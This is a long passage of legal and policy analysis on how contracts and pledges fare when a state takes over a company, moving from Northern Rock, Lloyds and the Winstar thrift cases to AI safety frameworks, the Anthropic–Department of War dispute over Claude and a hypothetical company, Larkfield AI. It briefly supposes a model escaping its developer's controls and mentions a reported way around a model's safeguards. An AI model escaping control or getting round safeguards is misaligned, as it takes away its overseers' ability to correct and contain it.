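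The bank also promised to wait at least six months after a homeowner first fell into arrears before repossessing the home. It reported that, in the cases that ended in repossession, it had worked with the customer for an average of 15 months first. Keeping this promise fitted the government's policy of limiting repossessions, so it does not show what the bank would have done if the Treasury had wanted its money back faster.

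### Lloyds and its Scottish foundation

Lloyds had a similar covenant, but its foundation fared differently, partly because no law ended the covenant. The promise dated from the sale of the Trustee Savings Bank (TSB) to private shareholders. In a letter printed in Hansard (1985), TSB undertook to set up charitable foundations for the different parts of the United Kingdom and the Channel Islands. In four deeds in 1986, it promised the foundations a combined 1% of its pre-tax profits, and Lloyds took on the commitment when it merged with TSB.

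A new deed in 1997 set the Scottish foundation's share at 0.1946% of profits, averaged over three years, with a minimum payment of £38,920. In the 2008 crisis Lloyds rescued another bank, HBOS, and then needed public money. The state became its largest shareholder but never took it over completely. The state held 39% when The Herald reported that the government was ready to start selling. The deed still bound Lloyds, as did its other contracts.

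Lloyds argued that 1% of the enlarged group's profits was too much, and proposed halving the foundations' share and having a say in where the grants went. The foundations for the rest of the British Isles accepted a cut, according to The Independent's *Lloyds' charity cuts ruin TSB bicentenary*. The Scottish foundation refused, and in February 2010 Lloyds gave notice to end their covenant. Mary Craig, the Scottish foundation's chief executive, called this "an act of determined vandalism" in Civil Society's *Lloyds Banking Group cancels covenant with Scottish foundation* (2010), but accepted that the bank was within its legal rights.

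The nine-year notice period was very valuable to the charity because it could plan, look for other money and keep receiving its share if profits recovered. The Northern Rock deed, by contrast, ended on the morning of the takeover. Lloyds also said it would set up a separate Bank of Scotland Foundation, much as Virgin Money later set up a new charity. In each case, a company stopped funding a charity that had a claim to its profits and set up another on new terms.

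Lloyds and the Scottish foundation also went to court over the payment for 2009. Lloyds had bought HBOS for about half of what accountants considered its assets to be worth, and recorded the difference as a gain of more than £11 billion. This turned a loss of over £10 billion into a profit of just over £1 billion. Lloyds owed the foundation £3,543,333 if the gain counted and £38,920 if it did not.

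In *Lloyds TSB Foundation for Scotland v Lloyds Banking Group Plc* (2013), the UK Supreme Court found for the bank. Lord Mance explained that in 1997 neither the law nor accounting practice allowed a company to count an unrealized gain, like the one from the purchase of HBOS, as profit, and that nobody could have foreseen the change. The deed therefore referred to realized profits. The foundation's reading would also have had an odd result. The foundation would have benefited from the paper gain on buying HBOS but not from a realized gain on selling it later, because the deed excluded profits from selling a business.

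Lloyds also argued that a court could adjust a contract when unforeseen events had changed its effect in practice. Lloyds won without this argument, which Lord Hope rejected. He said Scots law gave courts no such general power, and noted that Lloyds had chosen to buy HBOS. A company that has promised a share of its profits can therefore insist on a careful reading of the word "profits," but it cannot get a judge to ease the terms when a crisis makes the promise expensive.

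The Herald reported after the judgment that the formal covenant was due to end in 2019. The charity changed its name to the Corra Foundation a few months before its last scheduled payment, according to Scottish Financial News' *Lloyds TSB charity rebrands as Corra Foundation*. It kept operating after the end of the covenant that had created it, whereas the Northern Rock Foundation did not find other money in time.

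### The housing contributions of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owed a similar payment, to support affordable housing, under the 2008 law that gave their conservator its powers. *Fannie Mae & Freddie Mac Affordable Housing Allocations*, a page from their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), gives the rate as 4.2 basis points, or 0.042%, of their new business. A company that bought a $250,000 mortgage therefore had to set aside $105. Most of the money was for two public funds, the Housing Trust Fund and the Capital Magnet Fund.

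This amount depended on how much business the companies did rather than their profits, so it was due even when they were losing money. Congress therefore let the agency's director suspend the payments temporarily. The director could do so if the payments were contributing to a company's financial instability, leaving it short of capital, or preventing it from completing a plan to rebuild its capital, or if they would have any of these effects.

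The agency suspended the contributions on 13 November 2008, two months after taking control of both companies, and the suspension lasted six years. Housing groups sued in July 2013. The agency replied that the companies' financial future was still uncertain, as quoted by ValuePlays, an investment blog. Thirty-three senators asked for the payments to resume. An opposing letter, reproduced in Vote Smart's *Letter to Mel Watt, Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2014), argued that taxpayers should not fund housing programs through companies that still depended on a federal line of credit.

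Both sides had reasonable arguments. The companies were profitable again by then, which made the original grounds for the suspension look weak, but they could not build up much capital because nearly all their profits went to the Treasury. The law called the suspension temporary but set no time limit, and the official who decided whether to continue it was also running the companies.

FHFA (2014) announced on 11 December 2014 that its new director, Mel Watt, had reversed the suspension. Congress did not have to act, because the duty had remained in the statute. The agency also barred the companies by rule from passing the cost on to the lenders who sold them mortgages. The companies contributed $1.251 billion for 2015 to 2017, according to the FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA Oversight of Affordable Housing* (2018). If they did similar amounts of business during the suspension, the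 housing programs lost about $2.5 billion.

### Miners' welfare and gas workers' bonuses

The welfare promises that Britain's coal industry made to its miners rested on statute too. A 1920 law created a miners' welfare fund, financed by levies on coal output and mining royalties. The fund survived the takeover of the mines in 1947, when Parliament gave the miners who used the welfare halls a vote on changes to their trusts, as described earlier.

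Five years later, the UK Parliament's *Miners' Welfare Act 1952* ended the royalties levy, wound up the fund and dissolved the commission that ran it. The National Coal Board took over facilities connected with work at the pit, along with their obligations. These included unfinished buildings, so a contractor building a colliery bathhouse would have had the Board as its customer from 1 July 1952. The fund's remaining cash was divided between the Board and a new body, the Coal Industry Social Welfare Organisation, to which the Act also required the Board to make payments.

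The miners lost a dedicated fund, but somebody still had a legal duty to pay for their welfare. The coal Act gave their customary pensions similar protection by guaranteeing substitute benefits, although it left pensions out of the contract transfer. Whether every retired clerk received as much as before depended on regulations and local records.

Some British gas companies had shared profits with their workers since the nineteenth century. At the South Metropolitan Gas Company in London, workers' bonuses rose when the company cut the price of gas. Such schemes could not continue unchanged after area boards replaced the companies in 1949, because workers could no longer hold shares in the company or receive a bonus based on its results. One way to preserve such a promise, already used in the electricity law, was to estimate what the old company's profits would have been. It is unclear what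 gas workers received for the loss of their schemes, so the schemes are weak evidence either way.

### Enforcement and outcomes

The table compares these promises. "Takeover law" includes later laws that reorganized the same industry.

| Promise | Who could enforce it | Did the takeover law mention it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock's 5% covenant | The foundation, in court | Yes, to end it | Dropped in 2008 |
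| £15 million a year from Northern Rock | Probably nobody in court | No | Almost certainly kept until it ended in 2010 |
| Northern Rock's limits on its market share | Nobody directly, though rivals could complain | No | Kept in 2008, by the bank's account |
| Lloyds's covenant in Scotland | The foundation, in court | No law took over the bank | Kept on its terms, then ended with nine years' notice |
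| American housing contributions | The companies' regulator | Yes, with grounds for suspending them | Suspended for six years, then restored |
| Miners' welfare | The minister, and in part the miners | Yes | Replaced in 1952 |
| Customary coal pensions | Pensioners, under regulations | Yes, as a group | Replaced with benefits that had to be as good |
| Gas workers' bonuses | Workers whose contracts included them | Unclear | Unclear |

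Even when a nationalization law mentioned a promise, that did not always help the people who relied on it. The Order covered Northern Rock's covenant because ministers wanted to end it. They needed a clause to do so only because the foundation had enforceable rights. They could have dropped a pledge made at a press conference without mentioning it in the Order.

The amount of money paid did not depend on legal force either. Northern Rock's 1% covenant and Lloyds's minimum payment were legally binding but produced almost nothing in bad years, while a political promise that probably nobody could enforce produced £45 million. That promise was for a fixed sum over a short period, so anyone could see whether ministers had kept it. But when it expired, the foundation had no legal claim to more money, whereas the housing programs in America still had a statute that a new director could apply.

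## Whether a state can cancel an obligation it has inherited

The Northern Rock Foundation's covenant ended when the state took over the bank, because the Order that transferred the bank's shares also ended the deed. An obligation can also pass to the state intact and end later. The legislature may cancel it, or the government may argue that no promise can bind it on that subject.

### What a legislature can cancel

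A state-owned company has no more right to break a contract than a private one, but the state can change the law. Parliament can end any contract by statute, and it cannot give up that power. William Blackstone wrote in 1765 that acts meant to limit later parliaments "bind not." A later Parliament could therefore repeal a nationalization act that guaranteed every inherited contract forever. The Northern Rock Order made limited use of this power by stopping lenders from treating the takeover as a default.

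Ministers who act without a new statute have less freedom. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a London hotel and argued that it owed the owner no compensation. The House of Lords rejected this argument in *Attorney General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel Ltd* (1920), because the common law gave the Crown no power to take property without paying and an 1842 statute required payment.

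Parliament can reverse even a result like that. In 1942, British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations to keep them from the Japanese army, and in 1964 the House of Lords ruled that the company was entitled to compensation. Parliament responded with the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished such claims retroactively.

The main legal restraint on Parliament today is the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects "possessions," including some contractual rights. A British court can declare that a statute breaches the Convention but cannot strike the statute down. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments wide latitude in economic policy. In 2012 it rejected a complaint from Northern Rock's shareholders, even though they had received nothing for their shares.

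Foreign investors may have more protection, because many treaties now let them take a state to arbitration. A promise in the contract itself gives weaker protection. Iran overrode Anglo-Iranian's concession even though the concession expressly barred it from doing so.

### The *Amphitrite*

A government may also claim to be free of a promise without passing any law. In 1918 the owners of a Swedish ship, the *Amphitrite*, feared that Britain would detain it if it entered a British port. British officials assured them that the ship could leave if at least 60% of its cargo was approved goods. It made one voyage on these terms. After the second, the government refused to let it leave, and the owners sold it and sued for breach of contract.

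The owners had delivered the cargo Britain wanted, but they lost their case and received no compensation. In *Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v The King* (1921), Mr Justice Rowlatt held that the assurance was not an enforceable contract. He said the Crown could bind itself by a commercial contract but could not "fetter its future executive action," which had to depend on the community's needs at the time.

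Rowlatt did not separate the question of whether a government can break its promise from the question of who should pay for breaking it. A government at war may well need the power to hold a ship despite its promise, but that doesn't mean the shipowner should bear the cost. He also left it unclear which contracts count as commercial. The defense that lawyers call "executive necessity" was even raised in *Director of Posts and Telegraphs v. Abbott*, an Australian dispute about a telephone that a customer wanted installed by 4 January.

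Later English judges narrowed the case. In 1948 Mr Justice Denning heard the claim of an army officer whom the Ministry of Pensions had refused a pension. The War Office had earlier told the officer that his disability was due to military service, so he had not obtained his own medical evidence. Denning held the Crown to the assurance and said it could plead executive necessity only if the contract, properly read, allowed it to. Other judges did not accept all of his reasoning, but the Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 1960, when a Crown tenant refused to pay rent for a period when the government had requisitioned the premises. The tenant lost because, by granting a lease, the Crown does not promise anything about how it will govern.

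On this approach, a court asks what the government promised rather than whether it could make promises at all. But no court has clearly overruled the *Amphitrite* decision. Perry (2015), in *Fetters on Prerogative Powers*, found that the decision had many critics and a few defenders, and that British and Canadian law were moving apart. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court let the government apply a blanket policy of never paying Britons' legal costs abroad, although a woman sentenced to death in Indonesia had asked for help with her appeal. The court held that the Crown could limit its own use of non-statutory powers in this way. In Ontario a judge had upheld a contract that limited such powers, but only because it was a business contract, about casino profits.

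Perry preferred the Canadian approach because the Crown has these powers for the public good and may later find that keeping its commitment would harm the public. This is a good reason to let a government break a commitment, but a weaker reason to let it do so without paying compensation.

A government would get little help from the *Amphitrite* case in cancelling most inherited obligations, because the rule in that case does not cover commercial contracts, and supply contracts and loans are clearly commercial. The successor body may also be separate from the Crown. In 1949 the Court of Appeal held that the British Transport Commission was, so ordinary housing law bound it as a landlord. A government would have a better chance of cancelling something like Northmoor's promise to stop making chlorine when the river readings are too high. If a ministry ran the plant and the city had no other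 way to disinfect its drinking water, the ministry could argue that no earlier promise should decide whether the plant stayed open.

### A delayed shipment of silk

American courts ask whether the government broke its contract as a party to it or only obstructed the contract in the course of governing. In December 1919 a New York buyer named Horowitz agreed to buy surplus silk from the army's Ordnance Department, which agreed to ship it within a day or two of his instructions. He resold the silk in January and finished paying for it in February. But the federal Railroad Administration, which was still running the railroads, had placed an embargo on silk freight. By the time the silk reached New York, on about 12 March, the price had fallen and his customer refused it, so he lost $10,811.84.

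In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Horowitz, who had bought goods from the government, could not recover his loss after a government rail embargo delayed their delivery. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the United States, when sued over a contract, is not liable for obstructions caused by its "public and general acts as a sovereign." A private seller could have blamed the embargo for the delay, and the Court did not want Horowitz to do better because the government had both sold him the goods and run the railroads.

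The doctrine does not let Congress simply cancel the government's debts. In the 1930s Congress tried to save money by repealing the law behind certain life insurance policies the government had sold to soldiers. The Supreme Court ruled in *Lynch v. United States* (1934) that this was "not the practice of economy, but an act of repudiation." The repeal was aimed at the government's own promises, unlike the embargo, which applied to everybody's silk. Many statutes fall somewhere between the two, including the one that led to the most important modern case.

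### The accounting promise to savings banks

High interest rates ruined many American savings banks, known as thrifts, in the early 1980s. The thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages, and about 435 failed between 1981 and 1983. A federal agency, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), insured the deposits. By 1985 it had $4.55 billion in reserves, but closing all the insolvent thrifts would have cost an estimated $15.8 billion.

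Regulators therefore persuaded healthier companies to take over the failing thrifts. They had little cash to offer, so they used favorable accounting as an incentive. When a company buys a business for more than its identifiable assets are worth, it can record the difference as an asset called goodwill. In these mergers, goodwill was mostly the amount by which the failed thrift's debts exceeded its assets. Regulators let the buyer count this goodwill toward the capital the law required it to hold, and write it off over as long as 40 years.

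Glendale Federal, for example, had a net worth of $277 million in 1981 when it took over a Florida thrift whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. Without the accounting promise, Glendale would have been insolvent by about $460 million on the day of the merger. The merger saved FSLIC from having to close the Florida thrift. Glendale's accountants thought closing it would have cost about $800 million after the sale of its assets.

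In 1989 Congress concluded that such accounting had hidden the size of the crisis. A new law abolished FSLIC, required every thrift to hold real capital, and phased out the use of goodwill by 1995. Regulators seized two thrifts, owned by Winstar Corporation and the Statesman Group, that had relied on similar promises. Glendale survived by raising a large sum from private investors. All three companies sued for damages.

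### Why the government had to pay

In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court found the government liable by seven votes to two, but the seven justices in the majority did not agree on the reasons.

The government argued that the documents merely described the rules in force at the time. Justice David Souter, who wrote the main opinion, thought it would have been "madness" for the companies to stake their existence on rules that regulators could change the next day. Regulators had changed the capital rules three times in 1982 alone. So he read the documents as a promise about who would bear the loss if the rules changed. He borrowed an example from an earlier justice, Oliver Wendell Holmes, of a person who promises that it will rain tomorrow. That person cannot control the weather but can agree to pay if it stays dry.

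This reading let Souter avoid the unmistakability doctrine, under which a government surrenders a sovereign power, such as taxing or regulating, only if the contract says so unmistakably. A company that claims a lasting tax exemption has to meet this test even if it asks only for a refund, because the refund would cancel the tax. A contract to buy food for the army gives up no such power, so the doctrine does not apply. Souter treated the thrifts' contracts like the food contract because the companies accepted that Congress could change the capital rules and that they had to obey the new ones, and asked only to be compensated for their losses.

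The government also relied on *Horowitz*. Souter and two other justices answered that the 1989 law was not "public and general," because a substantial part of its effect was to release the government from its own contracts. Members of Congress had said so during the debates. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor did not join that part of the opinion, but she agreed with Souter's other answer, that even a general law excuses a party only if the contract assumed that no such law would be passed. These contracts made no such assumption, since they existed because everyone knew the rules might change.

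Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two other justices, reached the same result more directly. He thought the unmistakability doctrine did apply and that the companies had satisfied it. He reasoned that a promise to regulate in a certain way only for as long as the government chooses is not a promise, and that nobody would have taken over a failing thrift in exchange for that. He accepted that people who deal with the government may have to meet strict requirements, but wrote that they need not meet them twice.

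Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined most of his opinion. He objected that Souter had interpreted the contracts before asking whether a rule of interpretation applied to them. He also thought the distinction would not last, because a lawyer seeking a tax exemption could simply claim that the government had agreed to pay for any new tax, which he said had "an Alice in Wonderland aspect." He did not want judges searching congressional speeches for selfish motives. He considered the 1989 law plainly general because it ran to 372 pages and applied the same capital rules to every thrift.

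Souter dealt with taxes by treating a refund as an exemption. But Rehnquist was right that the line between damages and exemptions is blurred in other cases. No court had yet calculated the damages in *Winstar*, so no one could be sure how closely they would match the value of an exemption. Scalia's reasoning avoids this problem and is easier to defend.

The promise also outlasted the agency that made it. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements* (1998) that these claims should be paid from a fund that held what was left of FSLIC. By then the government faced more than 200 similar cases, according to Murphy (2001), in *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand*. The government won a later case, described in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, in which an appeals court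 held that the investors had accepted the risk of new rules under the express terms of their contract.

### What the winners received

None of the companies got its accounting treatment back. Congress kept the new rules, and the seized thrifts stayed closed. In 1999 a trial court awarded Glendale about $909 million. An appeals court rejected the method of calculation, and the final award was about $381 million.

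Money is the usual remedy for a broken contract, whoever breaks it, and a claimant generally has to prove a loss to get more than a token sum. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in 1935 to a bondholder named Perry, who owned a $10,000 government bond that promised payment in gold. Congress had devalued the dollar and refused to honor the promise, so Perry asked for $16,931.25. The Court agreed that Congress could not repudiate the promise, but it awarded him nothing extra because he had not shown that payment in paper dollars left him worse off. Even if the government had paid him in gold, he could not legally have kept it or sold it freely.

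British law is similar. A court can award damages against the Crown and declare what a contract requires, but a 1947 statute prevents it from ordering the Crown to perform. It can order a successor body that is not part of the Crown to perform, though damages are still the normal remedy.

### One promise in three forms

Northmoor's river pledge shows how much depends on money. Suppose the takeover law transfers all of Northmoor's obligations to a public company outside the Crown. During a chlorine shortage, the new managers stop the monthly tests and keep the plant running when pollution in the river exceeds the pledge's limit.

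In the first version, a trout farm downstream had been paying Northmoor £20,000 a year to test the river and to stop production when necessary. The farm now spends £6,000 on its own tests and loses trout worth £150,000. If it can prove that the breach caused these losses, the public company owes it £156,000. Managers who expect that bill have a reason to stop the plant. If Parliament cancels the contract instead, the farm can at least state how much it has lost when it asks for compensation.

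In the second version, a conservation charity paid £1 for the same promise. The payment is enough to make a contract in English law, and the contract passes to the public company. But the charity owns no trout, so its loss is close to zero. A court might award it the £6,000 if it reasonably paid for replacement tests. The charity can't buy a replacement for the promise to stop production, and would probably receive a token sum for breach of that promise.

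The charity could ask for a court order instead. English judges are fairly willing to enforce a promise *not* to do something, such as a promise not to run a plant while the river is polluted. The charity would have to act quickly, and it would get no such order if a ministry ran the plant. It would have been safer with a contract that fixed a payment for each day of breach. A court would enforce that payment unless the sum was out of all proportion to the charity's legitimate interest.

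In the third version, which is what actually happened, Northmoor made the pledge at a press conference, so there is no contract to transfer or cancel. A farmer whose fish die can sue over the pollution, but only after the damage that the pledge was supposed to prevent.

The river is equally polluted in all three versions, but only the trout farm has a claim large enough to influence the managers. A promise has little protection if breaking it causes no loss to any identifiable person, even if the new owner inherits it word for word.

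British public law provides one exception, which does not depend on financial loss. In 1999 the Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing a home for severely disabled people because the authority had promised a few residents that they could live there for life. The authority had made that promise itself, to a small group, whereas Northmoor was a private company making a pledge to everybody. If a minister repeated the river pledge to the villagers after the takeover, they would have a better argument than they had against Northmoor, although a court could still let the minister break the promise for a strong enough public reason.

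## What the precedents suggest for AI safety pledges

As of December 2026, the United States has not nationalized an AI company. Public debate often fails to distinguish between a government taking some of a company's shares, ordering the company to do something, and taking over the whole business. Each would affect safety pledges differently.

### Proposals for public shareholdings

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump said that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would make the public a partner in the AI revolution. His administration already held stakes in about 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel, according to an estimate quoted in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Trump was still exploring the idea on 22 June, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026).

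Senator Bernie Sanders had announced his own plan on 2 June. The text of his bill came out on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, as PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) explains, and the companies would pay by giving shares to a public fund. The tax would apply to AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly revenue. The government would be equally represented on their boards and could block decisions that harm the public, according to 杨, in *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税*, an article based on Bloomberg's reporting. The bill has not become law. In August a congressional report warned that it could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*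 (2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had privately suggested a public stake to officials before Sanders announced his plan. By July he was proposing that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by 6 July, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026). None of these proposals appears to have led to a public stake so far.

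Giving the state 5% or even 50% of the shares would leave a company's contracts and pledges in place, as the AIG bonuses showed. Under the Sanders bill, the public directors could probably stop a company from weakening its safety rules if they thought this would harm the public. They would need votes from the other directors to strengthen the rules. The public fund would be worth more if the companies grew quickly, so its directors would have a financial reason to approve a profitable model early.

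### The dispute over Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

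In the autumn of 2025 the Department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

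On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, the Department would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the government's contractors. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied that national security depended on it.

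Anthropic refused. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk under two laws. Lin set aside one of the labels on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for its views on AI regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinions in detail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case,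 which was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The supply chain label cost Anthropic business but gave the government no control over the company. An order under the Defense Production Act would have gone further, but Anthropic would still have kept its owners, staff and other contracts. The Act protects a company from damages if obeying an order makes it break a contract with someone else, so a customer who lost service because the military came first would have had no claim. But jhallard, a former technical worker at a leading AI company, acknowledges in *Can You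 Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that it is unclear how the Act could have applied to this dispute.

### The legal form of the pledges

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised to publish safety frameworks and to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, but nobody paid the companies to make them, and a company that withdraws faces no penalty. The commitments are now mostly of historical interest, because the companies' own frameworks are more specific.

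In a safety framework, a company tells the public how it will test its models and what safeguards it will add as the models become more dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires stronger controls when a model reaches set levels of ability in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or improving AI itself, as The Cairo Review notes. Google DeepMind's framework uses similar thresholds.

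The companies can rewrite these documents and have done so. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026, partly because its competitors had not made the same commitment, it replaced this with a much more conditional one. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

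Two laws now give the frameworks some legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company therefore breaks the law if it ignores its published threshold, but probably not if it openly raises the threshold first. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company or order a model off the European market. Neither law sets a fixed level of danger at which a company must hold back a model.

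Testing agreements have a named counterparty. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since joined, according to a Commerce Department page. The Cairo Review reports that officials soon took the page down. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites companies to give the government access 30 days before release. Testing is still voluntary under American law, so a company could leave, although some executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access.

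Usage limits in customer contracts differ from an AI company's safety pledges because the customer makes the promise. The Department of War agreed not to use Claude for two purposes, and only Anthropic could have sued if the Department broke that agreement. Anthropic could not change the contract without the Department's consent, though AI companies' standard terms usually let them update their usage rules. No American law imposes the same two limits.

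In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter suggests that this might apply if the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies and can amend the charter, and no law requires it to help anyone. If the government nationalized a competitor and asked for help, OpenAI could refuse on the grounds that the state did not share its values.

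When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a safety committee would have the power to halt a model's release. This promise is firmer than the other pledges about releasing models, which almost nobody has legal means to enforce, because the attorneys general do have such means.

### One company under five kinds of takeover

A full takeover of an AI company would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and the Constitution. The Cairo Review therefore expects the US government to add controls in stages and leave the companies privately owned, unless a crisis leads it to do otherwise. But at least one draft bill, from Senator Marsha Blackburn, mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence.

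Suppose a company called Larkfield AI has made four promises. It has promised a hospital group, which pays it $10 million a year for a model, that it will supply only versions that pass agreed medical tests. It has agreed to let the US government's institute test new models before release. Under its published threshold, it will not release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until outside experts have tried and failed to get around the safeguards. And it has joined nine competitors in a public pledge to pause training if any of the ten finds a model escaping its controls.

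The table gives the most likely result for each promise if the takeover law does not mention it specifically.

| Method | Customer contract | Testing agreement | Published release threshold | Joint public pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share takeover | Continues | Continues, but the state is now on both sides | Remains company policy until the new directors change it | The company is still a member and can leave |
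| Statutory transfer to a public board | Passes or lapses under the law's general rule | Passes only if the general rule covers it | Does not pass | Does not pass |
| Purchase from a receiver | Stays behind unless both sides agree to move it | Stays behind | Stays behind | Stays behind |
| Expropriation of a foreign company | Stays with the old company, which may be unable to perform it | Stays with the old company | Does not bind the state | Stays with the old company |
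| Temporary seizure | Stays in force, but officials decide whether to perform it | Officials decide whether to continue | Officials can replace it with their own rule | The company is still a member but cannot keep its promise alone |

The hospital group is in the best position. After a share takeover, Larkfield would still owe it a tested model, as Northern Rock still owed its depositors. In a statutory transfer, the contract would pass to the new owner unless rejected if Congress copied the British coal rule, or lapse unless ratified if it copied the Indian one. A buyer purchasing from a receiver could decline to take on the contract and offer the hospitals a new one at a higher price, as the new Rolls-Royce did with Lockheed.

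Even so, the contract mainly protects the hospitals' money. If the new owner cancelled it with two years left and another supplier charged $12 million a year, the hospitals could claim about $4 million, but they would not get the tested model. If they had to claim against the old company after a receivership, they might not collect the money either.

The testing agreement has the opposite problem, because its counterparty would be part of the new owner. Britain's 1947 transport law ended contracts that would have left the Transport Commission on both sides. Larkfield and the testing institute could remain separate legal entities, so the agreement could survive a share takeover, but one government body is unlikely to sue another for withholding a model. An agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute would be more useful after an American takeover, because the institute would still be independent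 of the owner and could say publicly that it had lost access.

Nationalization would weaken usage limits in the same way. If the government owned Anthropic, the right to object to a military use of Claude would belong to a company whose directors the government appointed.

The published threshold most resembles Northmoor's river pledge. A transfer clause like the coal Act's would not cover a statement on Larkfield's website. A foreign owner could also bring an international claim for compensation, but this would do little to protect the pledge. For instance, if Britain took London-based Google DeepMind from its American parent, the parent could demand payment for the business, but the British government would decide which models to release.

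California's law could help after a share takeover, because Larkfield would still have to publish its framework and explain any changes to it. The law would help much less if a federal agency ran the models itself. States generally cannot regulate federal operations without Congress's consent, so California's attorney general probably could not fine the agency.

The other members of the joint pledge promised to pause partly because Larkfield did, and they could withdraw if its successor refused to join. But competitors watch each other closely, which may have helped Northern Rock keep to its market-share limits. Larkfield's nine competitors could put similar pressure on its successor if they could find out whether the state was still training models, but this would be difficult if the project were classified.

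### Why a state owner might keep the pledges

The people who wrote Larkfield's safety rules would probably still work there just after a takeover. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders think nationalization could even return OpenAI and Anthropic to their original mission of developing AI safely, because investors would no longer be pressing for profit. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they propose turning the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially.

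This would be closest to the Rolls-Royce purchase, so the old companies' pledges would not pass automatically. The new laboratories would get their rules from Congress and their habits from the existing staff. But Schneier and Sanders would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave. Jhallard expects senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, to be among the first to leave if the government forced a company to remove safeguards. Many of them are rich, and California law lets them join a competitor at once. Egypt threatened Suez Canal employees with prison to keep them, but an American government could not lawfully do that in peacetime.

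Jhallard's prediction comes from a thought experiment about coercion, and a friendly rescue might go better. The Centralia mine disaster is a different reason for caution, because it happened even though the managers had stayed in place and the stricter Krug-Lewis code was in force. Keeping an AI company's staff preserves their knowledge, but they also need the authority to delay a release.

Supporters of public ownership also expect the state to want safety for its own sake. Senator Sanders argues that a few rich people seeking profit should not control the technology. In 2026 the government acted more cautiously than a developer on at least one occasion. It temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because officials believed they had learned of a way around its safeguards. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic thought the problem was too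 limited to justify broad restrictions.

In the Claude dispute, however, the government wanted fewer limits than the company did. This is compatible with the Fable 5 restriction, which affected what outsiders could do with a model, because the usage limits in the Claude dispute applied to the government itself. A state owner would therefore have more reason to keep Larkfield's threshold on biological weapons than a ban on domestic surveillance. It might still apply the threshold only to public release, and remain free to use the model itself.

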